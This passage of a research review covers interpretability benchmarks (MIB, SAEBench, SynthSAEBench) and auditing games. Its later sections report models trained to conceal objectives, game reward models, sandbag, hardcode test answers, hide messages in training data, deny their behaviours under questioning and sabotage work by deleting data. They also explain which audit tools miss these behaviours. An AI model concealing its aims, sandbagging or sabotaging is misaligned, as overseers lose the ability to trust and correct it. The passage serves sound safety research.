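The pragmatic response works for a developer who wants to remove an unwanted behavior from a model. It's less useful to an auditor who needs to know whether a model reaches its answers in an acceptable way, because two equally faithful circuits could lead the auditor to different conclusions.

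The same disagreement arose over DAS. According to Méloux and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that an intervention can activate a dormant pathway, which affects the output when activated but plays no part in the model's normal computation. DAS could then find a direction that controls the answer without finding how the model normally produces it. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that researchers can still use the resulting explanation to predict and manipulate the model. Both points can be true, since predicting and manipulating a model is a different aim from finding how it normally produces its answers.

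### When the map finds what it is looking for

A more basic objection is that a sufficiently complex map can fit a chosen algorithm even to a network with random weights, as Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025. As with stitching, such a map can identify the input from its activation and output whatever activation leads to the required answer. Here it could compute the carry itself and put the result in a coordinate that looks like a feature, even if the network never computes a carry.

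*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* mentions this risk for the non-linear entry from Hirlimann and colleagues and calls for additional validation. The risk may be limited here because the added steps were active only during training. Their simpler version, which lacks the extra network layers, did about as well, so the most flexible part of the method doesn't explain the gains.

One defence is to restrict the map, as DAS does by using a rotation. A rotation can't do elaborate calculations of its own, so a match found by DAS is stronger evidence than one found by an arbitrary network. But the restriction assumes that models store variables along straight directions. If a model stores one differently, DAS will miss it, and a more flexible map could again do the calculations itself.

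Testing on new inputs also helps, because a map that has memorised the training names should fail on the new names in MIB's private set. But a map that has learned a general rule for computing the variable could pass even if the model doesn't use that rule. As with similarity scores, an untrained copy of the model would be a useful additional control. If the same kind of map scored nearly as high on the copy, the trained model's score would probably be due mostly to the map.

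### Why a good score does not make two models comparable

MIB's scores are much less informative about models than about methods. Faithfulness is measured relative to each model's own margin, so a full model scores 1 whether it prefers the right name slightly or strongly. EAP-IG on inputs has a CMD of 0.06 on the colour questions in Gemma-2 and 0.14 in Llama. The difference could mean that Llama spreads the computation over more connections, or that the gradient estimates are less accurate in Llama.

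The causal variable track seems better suited to comparing models because it tests for the same variable in each. But a score is only a lower limit on what a better method might find, so equal scores may not mean that two models separate a city's continent from its other attributes equally well. DAS averaged 75 per cent for the continent in both Gemma-2 and Llama, and Hirlimann and colleagues then reached 84 per cent in Llama without changing the model. They submitted no result for Gemma-2, so it is not known whether its score would have risen by the same amount.

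Perfect scores for circuits in two models wouldn't show that the circuits match. Each circuit is a list of one model's components, and an attention head in Llama has no predefined counterpart in Gemma-2. Checking for a match would still require comparing the circuits' computations with a test of interpretive equivalence, such as Sun and Toneva's.

The leaderboard evaluates uploaded circuits by running them in models with public weights. The developer of a closed model could run the public tests on it, but for an independent score on the private set, either the evaluators would need the model's weights or the developer would need the private questions.

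## Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, and how reliable they are

Nobody has a list of the features a language model really uses, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures, and they often justify a new design by a small improvement in one of these. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collected eight such measures and applied them to more than 200 SAEs. The following year, one of the benchmark's authors audited it and advised against using two of the eight.

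### Why reconstruction and sparsity are not enough

In the basic design, training an SAE minimises its reconstruction error plus a penalty that discourages it from using many features:

$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|h\|_1$$

where $x$ is the activation, $\hat x$ its reconstruction, $h$ the list of feature values, and $\lambda$ the weight given to sparsity. Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of features active at once. For reconstruction they often report the loss recovered:

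$$\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\mathrm{orig}}-H_0}$$

Here $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the model's normal error in predicting text, $H^*$ is its error when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its error when zeros replace it. If these were 2.0, 2.2 and 10.0, the score would be 0.975.

An SAE can do well on both reconstruction and sparsity and still be useless. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with a separate feature for every activation. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, but researchers would learn nothing from it.

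Feature absorption is a more realistic problem. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for mammals and another for pigs. Both are active whenever a text mentions a pig, which is redundant because every pig is a mammal. The SAE can use one fewer active feature by turning off the mammal feature for pigs and having the pig feature also represent "mammal". This increases sparsity without harming the reconstruction, but the label "mammal" is now wrong in a way that's hard to notice. Similarly, a feature for words beginning with S might fail on an arbitrary 5 per cent of them.

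### What SAEBench measures instead

Sparse probing tests whether a few features match a concept that people have already named. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks on topics such as the language of a text or the profession of the person it describes. For each task, the benchmark finds the $k$ features whose average values differ most between the two classes and trains a probe on those features alone. High accuracy with $k=1$ means that a single feature comes close to matching the concept.

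Automated interpretation tests whether a description of a feature predicts which texts activate it. A language model reads texts that activate the feature and writes the description. It then gets 14 more passages, four chosen because they activate the feature and ten chosen at random, and uses the description to predict which ones activate it. The score is the accuracy of these predictions. If none of the random passages activated the feature, a model that always answered "no" would score 0.71, so a score of 0.8 would be only 0.09 above that baseline.

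Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether the dictionary keeps two concepts apart:

1. The evaluator trains a probe to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The probe can rely on profession, gender or both.
2. The evaluator finds the features most closely associated with gender and sets them to zero.
3. The evaluator tests the probe on a balanced set, which includes female professors and male nurses.

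The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

$$\mathrm{SCR}=\frac{A_{\mathrm{ablated}}-A_{\mathrm{biased}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}}-A_{\mathrm{biased}}}$$

The oracle is a probe trained directly on the intended concept. If the biased probe gets 60 per cent right, the oracle 95 per cent, and the probe without the gender features 81 per cent, the score is (81 − 60)/(95 − 60), or 0.6.

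Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) applies a similar idea to several classes. The evaluator trains one probe per class, for example for dentists, attorneys and architects, then removes the features most relevant to one class. With $A_j$ for the accuracy of probe $j$ and $A_{i,j}$ for its accuracy after the removal of class $i$'s features,

$$\mathrm{TPP}=\operatorname{mean}_{i=j}(A_j-A_{i,j})-\operatorname{mean}_{i\neq j}(A_j-A_{i,j})$$

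If removing the features relevant to each probe lowers that probe's accuracy by 20 points and the other probes' accuracy by 2 points on average, TPP is 0.18. Both SCR and TPP depend on how many features the evaluator removes, and SAEBench covers up to 500.

The disentanglement score comes from RAVEL, a dataset for testing whether one fact can be changed while others stay the same, and averages success at changing the one and preserving the others. The remaining metrics measure feature absorption and the removal of dangerous biological knowledge.

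These metrics often gave different results from the older ones. Matryoshka SAEs train a small dictionary nested inside larger ones so that general concepts keep their own features. They reconstructed activations less well than some rivals but did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity. Wider dictionaries improved reconstruction and automated interpretation for every design but worsened absorption and SCR for most. Karvonen and colleagues warn against merging the metrics into one score, since any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

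### Running the same test twice

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) first ran six of the evaluations five times each on one SAE with about 65,000 features, from Google's Gemma Scope collection. He changed only the evaluation's random seed between runs, so any variation in the scores had to be noise.

The audit includes sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that tunes each probe more carefully. Sae-probes uses 113 datasets that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*

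| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, top 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, top 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, top 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

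The last column gives the gap that two SAEs need before a single run of each can rank them with 95 per cent confidence. The difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt2$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of one score. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so Chanin uses the $t$-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

$$|\Delta|^*=t_{0.025,4}\,s\sqrt2\approx 2.78\times1.41\,s\approx3.93\,s$$

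Suppose SAE P scores 0.36 on SCR with 500 features removed and SAE Q scores 0.30. The gap of 0.06 is below the threshold of 0.086, so we can't rank them from these two runs, even though P would look clearly better in a table of results. If P scores 0.815 on sae-probes and Q scores 0.800, the gap is a quarter as large but nearly twice the threshold of 0.008, so P does score higher on that metric.

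Evaluating each SAE three times lowers the threshold for the noisier metric to about 0.05 by Chanin's formula, so the gap of 0.06 would exceed it. His text gives a lower figure, which seems to leave out the correction for the small number of runs. Removing only the top 10 features also lowers the threshold, to 0.031. Karvonen and colleagues focused on the top 20 and noted that comparisons between designs no longer worked at 500.

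These thresholds apply to only one SAE. The standard deviation of SCR with 500 features was 0.007 on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.060 on one for GPT-2, so by the same formula the minimum difference ranges from about 0.03 to 0.24. Anyone reporting a small improvement should measure the noise on their own SAEs.

### Checkpoints and training seeds

A metric with low noise can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin next trained four SAEs on the middle of Gemma-2-2B, two Matryoshka and two standard, and scored them at intervals over 1.5 billion tokens of training. Scores for reconstruction, sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretation improved. SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs when the evaluation removed 50 or more features, as if training had made them worse. When it removed ten, TPP improved, but SCR still fell for both standard SAEs.

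A score can fall even if the metric works. Training could improve reconstruction while increasing absorption, which should lower a measure of separation. But whether the TPP score rose or fell also depended on how many features the evaluator removed, and there is no obvious reason why a dictionary's quality would depend on that number.

The differences that researchers usually care about are smaller than those between these four SAEs. Chanin therefore trained four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed in a single setting, each from three random seeds. For each of 34 metrics, he split the variation in scores into a share due to the variant, a share due to the training seed, and a share due to fluctuation between checkpoints. In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 20 per cent less than once in 1,000 trials. Only seven metrics passed that mark:

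- four core metrics that SAEBench reports alongside reconstruction: mean squared error, explained variance, cosine similarity and the share of features that ever activate
- sae-probes with $k=1$ and with $k=5$
- disentanglement

The first three are nearly the same measurement. Disentanglement also looks less reliable than the rest, because the simulation treated every score as independent, but scores from checkpoints of the same training run are not. The training seed accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in disentanglement and the variant for 25 per cent, and rankings of the variants were barely consistent across seeds. That leaves sae-probes as the only convincing measure of feature quality on this test.

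The gap of 0.015 between P and Q shows that one trained SAE scores higher than another, but not that P's design is better, because retraining both could reverse the order. In Chanin's experiment, a different SAE design scored highest on SCR with ten features for each of the three training seeds. Rankings by different metrics didn't match closely either. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for the four dissimilar SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones.

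### SAEs with known features

Whether a high score reflects a good dictionary is only answerable where someone knows the right features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial activations for this purpose. Their standard dataset has 16,384 features, each a direction $d_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions, and every activation is a weighted sum of the few that are active:

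$$a=\sum_i c_i d_i+b$$

About 34 of the benchmark's features are active at a time. Many features form hierarchies. For example, "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" can't be active together. Other features tend to occur together. The benchmark's recommended dictionary size is 4,096 features, because a real model probably has more features than any SAE can represent.

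One measure of success is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions when they are paired to maximize total similarity. Another is the F1 score, which combines precision (how often a feature's activations are correct) and recall (how often it activates when it should).

The best SAE design had an F1 score of about 0.88, while supervised probes on the same activations averaged 0.974. This setting is favourable for SAEs because every feature is a straight direction, which is what SAEs are designed for, so their poor results on language models can't be due only to concepts that aren't straight directions. The matching pursuit design had the best reconstruction but poor feature recovery, and its reconstruction improved as the true features overlapped more. It seems to have relied on the overlap without learning the features.

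Chanin used this dataset for the last part of his audit. He trained 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and the MCC, where 1 means the metric orders the SAEs correctly. The columns use 1, 4 and 16 features for sparse probing, and 10, 100 and 500 for the other metrics.

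| Metric | Fewest features | Middle | Most features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP, features the SAE should have learned | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features it had no room for | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did fairly well. TPP scores with ten features were unrelated to dictionary quality, and at every setting TPP tracked quality better on features the SAE wasn't supposed to contain than on those it was. SCR was useful with ten features, but with 500 it ranked the SAEs in nearly the reverse order of quality. Even with ten, it scored 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above a perfect dictionary that Chanin built from the true features.

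A likely reason is that a clean dictionary stores the unwanted concept in one or two features, so removing hundreds more mostly damages the concept the probe should keep. A messy dictionary spreads the unwanted concept across more features, so more of them have to be removed. This would also explain why SCR falls as an SAE improves with training.

Chanin's advice to drop SCR and TPP seems right for these settings, though one supporting result is weaker than it looks. The correlation for SCR with ten features ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across modified versions of the dataset, but he trained only five SAEs on each version, and a rank correlation over five items can vary a lot by chance.

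The metrics Chanin prefers are also limited in how well they detect wrong feature directions. He shuffled the directions that an SAE uses to rebuild activations, so that its features activated on the same texts as before but pointed in the wrong directions. Scores for sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretation barely changed, because these metrics use only the feature values. Scores for SCR, TPP and disentanglement fell sharply. Steering a model, or translating a direction into another model, requires the directions to be right. Without SCR and TPP, disentanglement is the main test of that, and SAEBench's version of it works only on Gemma-2-2B.

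### Comparisons with simpler methods

A benchmark that ranks SAEs against each other doesn't show that any of them is worth using. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs are useful on a practical task, training probes on Gemma-2-9B and repeating the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Their 113 datasets covered tasks ranging from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another.

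"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" tests whether adding probes built on SAE features to a set of ordinary methods, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours, improves test results. For each task, it uses whichever method does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, that was an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. Choosing by validation score is fairer than picking the best of many SAEs by test score, which would reward luck.

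SAE probes seemed more likely to succeed when training data was poor, because a dictionary of meaningful concepts might compensate for it. Kantamneni and colleagues tested them with as few as two training examples, with unbalanced classes, and with deliberately corrupted labels, but SAE probes had no advantage on average in any of these conditions. They also often generalised worse than logistic regression to altered inputs. For instance, one SAE probe was trained to detect the phrase "living room" and then tested on sentences in a different language. One of its eight features had a description about materials for scientific experiments, and the probe transferred slightly better when it used only the most relevant feature.

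*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compares ways of steering a model to write about a chosen concept. As Chanin summarises it, SAE features did worse than prompting the model or adding the difference between its average activations with and without the concept. He adds that Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly disappointing results on a safety-related probing task. In the same 2025 report, the team announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

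Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the *AxBench* comparison was unfair to SAEs. When they used labelled data to select and name the features, SAE steering came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a common lightweight fine-tuning method. Much of the earlier failure may therefore have come from choosing the wrong feature. But if an SAE needs labelled data to steer well, it loses its main advantage over methods that learn from labels directly.

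### Untrained models and different seeds

SAE features can also get convincing labels when they reflect little that the model has learned. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights. The SAEs for the trained model were much better at sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly better at automated interpretation. The random model's SAEs scored higher on TPP, though the two scores aren't really comparable because the probes for the random model were less accurate to begin with.

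A network with random weights still turns different words into different activations, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word or a group of words that often occur together. A language model can describe such a feature accurately even though the network has learned nothing. A good automated interpretation score therefore shows that a label fits a feature, but it is little evidence that the feature reflects anything the network learned in training.

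Chanin also cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on automated interpretation, sparse probing and causal editing. His own random control did worse than the trained SAE, scoring 0.745 against 0.881 on sae-probes and 0.694 against 0.790 on automated interpretation. The result probably depends on which parts of the SAE are random. Without a reported control, readers could still easily mistake a score of 0.745 for that of a mediocre trained SAE.

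Another problem is that the same SAE can learn different features each time it is trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed between runs and found that SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent of their features. They saw the same pattern in three language models, though an older SAE design was more stable than the popular TopK design, which keeps only the largest feature values.

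If a model has more features than the dictionary can hold, some variation between runs is expected, since each run could learn a different subset. The features may still be real, but a single run can't provide a complete list. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations instead of an inventory of what the model uses. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders varied between runs in a similar way.

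### Discovering concepts and detecting them

Defenders of SAEs reply that most of these tests evaluate SAEs on the wrong task. *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites, makes this argument. The probing and steering benchmarks, like *MIB*, test only concepts that somebody has already specified.

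This is a good reply to the probing results, and some evidence from 2026 supports it. The copyright feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in GPT-OSS-20B was a real discovery, although they used a crosscoder rather than an ordinary SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen's result supports steering with known concepts, but it isn't evidence about discovery.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAEs on tasks closer to discovery, such as noticing that a dataset has faulty labels or that a probe relies on a spurious pattern. SAEs looked promising, but simpler methods achieved similar results. Discovery tasks need baselines too, and these are harder to set up because nobody can count the concepts that every method missed. Models with planted behaviours make such a comparison possible because the organisers know which behaviours were planted and the auditors using SAEs don't.

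Unstable features are less of a problem for discovery than for measurement. If a feature in one dictionary leads a researcher to suspect that a model treats copyright unusually, the researcher can test this by steering the model or writing new prompts, even if a dictionary trained with another seed would lack that feature. Instability is a serious problem for claims about absence, such as "the model has no feature for deception", and for claims about quantity.

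### Why two developers' features are not in common units

Suppose one developer reports 15 features related to deception in its model and another reports 60. The second model might represent deception in more detail. It might also just have a wider dictionary, because a single feature in a narrow dictionary often splits into several more specific ones in a wide dictionary. The other settings matter as well:

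- Seed. If two runs on one model share only 30 per cent of their features, a difference between two models' lists may be no larger than the difference between two lists for the same model.
- Training text. An SAE has little chance to learn a feature for something that its training text rarely mentions. One trained on web pages may lack features that another finds in chats.
- Layer. In tests on two Gemma models, Karvonen and colleagues could remove biological knowledge through SAEs in earlier layers, but hardly at all in the latest layer they tried.

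Feature labels are no easier to compare than feature counts. Because of absorption, two features labeled "deception" may fail to activate on different examples of deception. Different language models may also have written the labels from different texts.

SAEBench scores don't solve this, as Chanin's repeated runs on four public SAEs show. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| SAE | sae-probes, $k=5$ | SCR, top 10 | Automated interpretation |
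|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 features | 0.806 | 0.287 | 0.820 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 features | 0.800 | 0.174 | 0.839 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 features | 0.785 | 0.121 | 0.860 |
| GPT-2 Small, 32,000 features | 0.724 | 0.128 | 0.868 |

The two SAEs for the same layer of Gemma differ by 0.113 on SCR, twice the gap between the wider Gemma SAE and the Llama SAE. On automated interpretation, the GPT-2 SAE scores highest, and its lead over both Gemma SAEs is too large to be noise. This doesn't show that GPT-2 is the most transparent of the three models, because the SAEs come from different projects and the scores reflect the SAEs as well as the models.

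Two developers could remove some of these differences by agreeing on an SAE design, width, training text and relative depth. They could also each train SAEs with several seeds and report only the features that recur, along with the scores of an SAE trained on a randomly initialised copy of each model. Even then, the same width might be more than enough for one model and too small for the other, since nobody knows how many features either model has. Findings are most likely to hold under a different SAE if a developer has confirmed them without relying on the original one, for example by showing that the model's behaviour changes as the feature's label predicts.

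## Audits of models with deliberately planted behaviours

An auditing game tests whether investigators can find a problem that nobody has described to them, which benchmarks that start from a named concept do not test. A red team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour. A blue team then investigates the model without knowing what the behaviour is, and the organisers check its answer against the behaviour that was planted.

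Organisers of an auditing game affect its result by choosing how much access the blue team gets, how long it has, how exact its answer must be, and whether to include harmless models. If every model has a planted behaviour, a team can suspect all of them without raising a false alarm. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) gave investigators two nearly identical models, only one of which had learned a harmful behaviour, so the investigators had to choose between them. Auditors of a real model seldom have a harmless twin to compare it with.

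### Human teams and automated auditors

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the models that rate answers during training. They taught it 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and trained it to conceal its objective when asked. Four teams then investigated it. As VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports, three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model through an API and did not find it.

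This suggests that access matters, but four teams is a small sample. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the API team. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data. VentureBeat reports that SAEs helped researchers identify features that were active when the model pursued its objective, but the result doesn't show how the teams would have done with the weights alone.

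Human players can't repeat a game once they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors for large samples. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced AI agents that can play the same game many times. An agent with chat, interpretability tools and training-data search found the Marks model's objective in 13 per cent of runs. When an outer loop pooled the findings of many runs, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and data search were both important for winning. Anthropic had developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

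Pooling probably lost some correct answers. If each run has a 13 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent runs succeeds is $1-0.87^5$, or about 50 per cent. With many runs, the findings should have included the right answer more than 42 per cent of the time, so the outer loop must sometimes have failed to select it.

### The models and tools in AuditBench

A single model organism can't show which auditing tools work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore trained 56 of them. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours:

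- Some behaviours can appear in almost any conversation. The model flatters the user, promotes itself, tries to form an emotional bond, or becomes more and more peppy.
- Others depend on the topic. The model withholds information from users who might harm animals, defends the dignity of inanimate objects, agrees with users who are wrong, invents citations about AI safety, criticises specific AI regulations, or favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.
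- The rest need a particular task or user. The model hardcodes the answers to impossible programming tests, writes reward functions that a system could exploit, hides messages about AI welfare in text it generates as training data, or gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, so the model learned from descriptions instead of demonstrations.

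Many of the resulting models confessed, meaning that they stated their planted behaviour when questioned. To make the models harder to audit, the researchers trained them against confession in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used examples of answers without a confession, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO) also used confessions as examples to avoid. According to a summary on Anthropic's blog, before this training, models trained on documents confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts and models trained on transcripts on about 9 per cent. After KTO, the rates were about 2 and 1 per cent. The 56 models cover every combination of the fourteen behaviours, two planting methods and two kinds of training against confession.

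The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questions the target until it has written 25,000 tokens, then submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A language model judges whether any of the ten is right. The agent can always chat with the target and set its system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it has one more tool.

Four of these are black-box tools. Prefilling lets the agent write the start of the target's reply. User persona sampling makes the target write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue text outside any chat. The fourth provides the results of Petri, a separate auditing program that holds many test conversations with the target. Three more tools are scaffolded versions of the first three. In these, another model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent receives all the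 target's responses.

The five white-box tools use the target's activations. Two steer the target, one towards honesty and the other towards how it responds to prefilled confessions. A third lists active SAE features. The fourth, the logit lens, treats a middle layer's activation as if it came from the last layer, which gives a list of likely next tokens. The fifth is an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words.

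### What the agent found

The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and configuration, for a total of 11,648 investigations. The table shows how often the agent found the planted behaviour across all 56 models.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
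| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri results | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the model's internals. But they rely on writing the start of the model's reply or removing the chat format, which most chat services don't let users do.

Text completion did especially well on models that had learned from documents, where the scaffolded version reached 86.6 per cent after SFT against confession and 82.6 per cent after KTO. Continuing plain text resembles the way these models were trained, so the tool may partly recover the training documents. On models that had learned from transcripts, the scaffolded tools helped much less, and the gains largely disappeared after KTO.

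The effect of the white-box tools also depended on the training. This table compares the average success rate with the five white-box tools to the rate with chat alone.

| Planted with | Trained against confession with | White-box tools compared with chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | up 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | SFT | roughly equal, both about 34% |
| Documents | KTO | down 3.5 points |
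| Transcripts | KTO | down 3.8 points |

The tools' scores varied widely around the average. In the first row, honesty steering scored 11 points below chat alone, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged about 51 per cent. Activation oracles and steering with prefilled confessions were the strongest. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any class of model.

SAEs did help the agent audit one model, which criticised AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs. With a list of SAE features, some of them related to AI governance, it asked about AI policy and found the behaviour in eight runs. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion. The researchers had also used this model, along with 11 others, to tune their tools. All 12 had gone through SFT rather than KTO, which might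 be one reason the white-box tools did better on SFT models.

The average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent for models trained on transcripts and then with KTO. Nine of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A tool builder who tested only on the easier models would not have found this.

AuditBench measures only whether the agent finds the planted behaviour. A run with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success, and every model has a planted behaviour, so the success rate does not measure false alarms. The benchmark has only 14 behaviours, so a different selection could change the ranking of the tools.

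### Why evidence from a tool may not help an investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by checking whether their output contained enough evidence to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three reasons for it.

Agents underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. The agent with the plain version succeeded in only about 15 per cent of runs on the document-trained behaviours that scaffolded text completion found reliably. When agents used prefilling, they often supplied words that the target would probably have written anyway.

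Noisy tools distract agents from approaches that would have worked. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They found the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but the animal welfare behaviour in only 37, compared with 60.

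Agents also fail to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. For the model that hardcoded test answers, the SAE features included directly relevant ones for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Thinking of a behaviour from a clue is much harder than recognising that the clue fits a behaviour already known.

A more capable investigator might make better use of the same output, and the researchers say the gap may narrow as agents improve. The SAE features may therefore have contained the necessary information despite the low scores. Still, the results show that a good score on a benchmark that tests SAEs, or any other tool, in isolation is weak evidence that the tool will help an audit.

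### The sandbagging game

A model sandbags when it hides its true abilities in a test. Sandbagging could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic used a game to test whether investigators could detect such models.

The game used ten models, five in a trial round and five in the final. A single blue team of three or four people had to say which ones were sandbagging. In the final, two were sandbagging and three were harmless, so the team could lose by accusing too many models. The team also had to support its accusations with evidence that a referee found clear.

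The final had two phases, both with the same five models. In the first, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes, and it classified one model correctly. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and was also allowed to train the models, and it classified two correctly. Guessing would get half of them right on average.

Deception probes flagged one of the sandbagging models and would have improved the team's predictions in the first phase. But the probes also produced false alarms, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. The team's caution was reasonable, but human experts can evidently also fail to act on useful evidence.

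After training on one correct answer to a question from the relevant test, the sandbagging models performed at their full ability. Some harmless models also improved, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training as a precaution for now, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

The UK's AI Security Institute called the results for the ten detection methods mixed. Several of them, including SAEs, were used only after the organisers had revealed the answers. Some looked promising, but Taylor and colleagues warn that this is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won with them.

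Hindsight can easily make a useless method look successful. Suppose a method gives each of the five models a random score. The two sandbagging models will get the top two scores one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two models out of five. If a researcher tries ten unrelated settings, such as different layers or prompts, the chance that at least one separates the groups perfectly is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65 per cent. A researcher who knows which models are sandbagging can pick out that setting, but a blue team has no way to tell it from the others.

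The game also had too few models and teams to estimate how often any method works. Even the score of one out of five isn't clearly worse than guessing, since a team that answered by tossing a coin would get one or none right 19 per cent of the time.

### Auditing a model that does not hide

Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit on an easier problem and got a much better result. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to avoid detection. They also included two harmless versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a human auditor had two hours to study the results.

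The auditor identified all five correctly, which guessing would achieve about 3 per cent of the time. The automated reports and scores alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Summaries of individual conversations almost always mentioned the sabotage, but the agent omitted it when condensing thousands of conversations into one report. The auditor found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most concerning scores.

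This audit relied on the models' behaviour and written reasoning, so it provides no evidence about tools that read activations. But it shows that a developer can test its actual audit procedure on versions of its own commercial model. Treutlein and colleagues limit their conclusion to overt sabotage and leave subtle sabotage and concealment to future work.

### How the training of a model organism affects the audit

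AuditBench showed that two models with the same behaviour can differ greatly in how easy they are to audit. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), by Szablewski and colleagues, found that interpretability results depend strongly on the training method. In October 2026, Wang, Bau and Wallace looked for an explanation in *How to Train Your Model Organism*.

They argue that researchers usually check whether the behaviour is present but rarely check what else the training changed. A model that has lost the ability to hold a conversation is a poor stand-in for a commercial one. They propose comparing each model organism with its base model on several measures:

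- how often it shows the behaviour when the trigger is present, and how often when it is absent
- its scores on tests of knowledge and conversation
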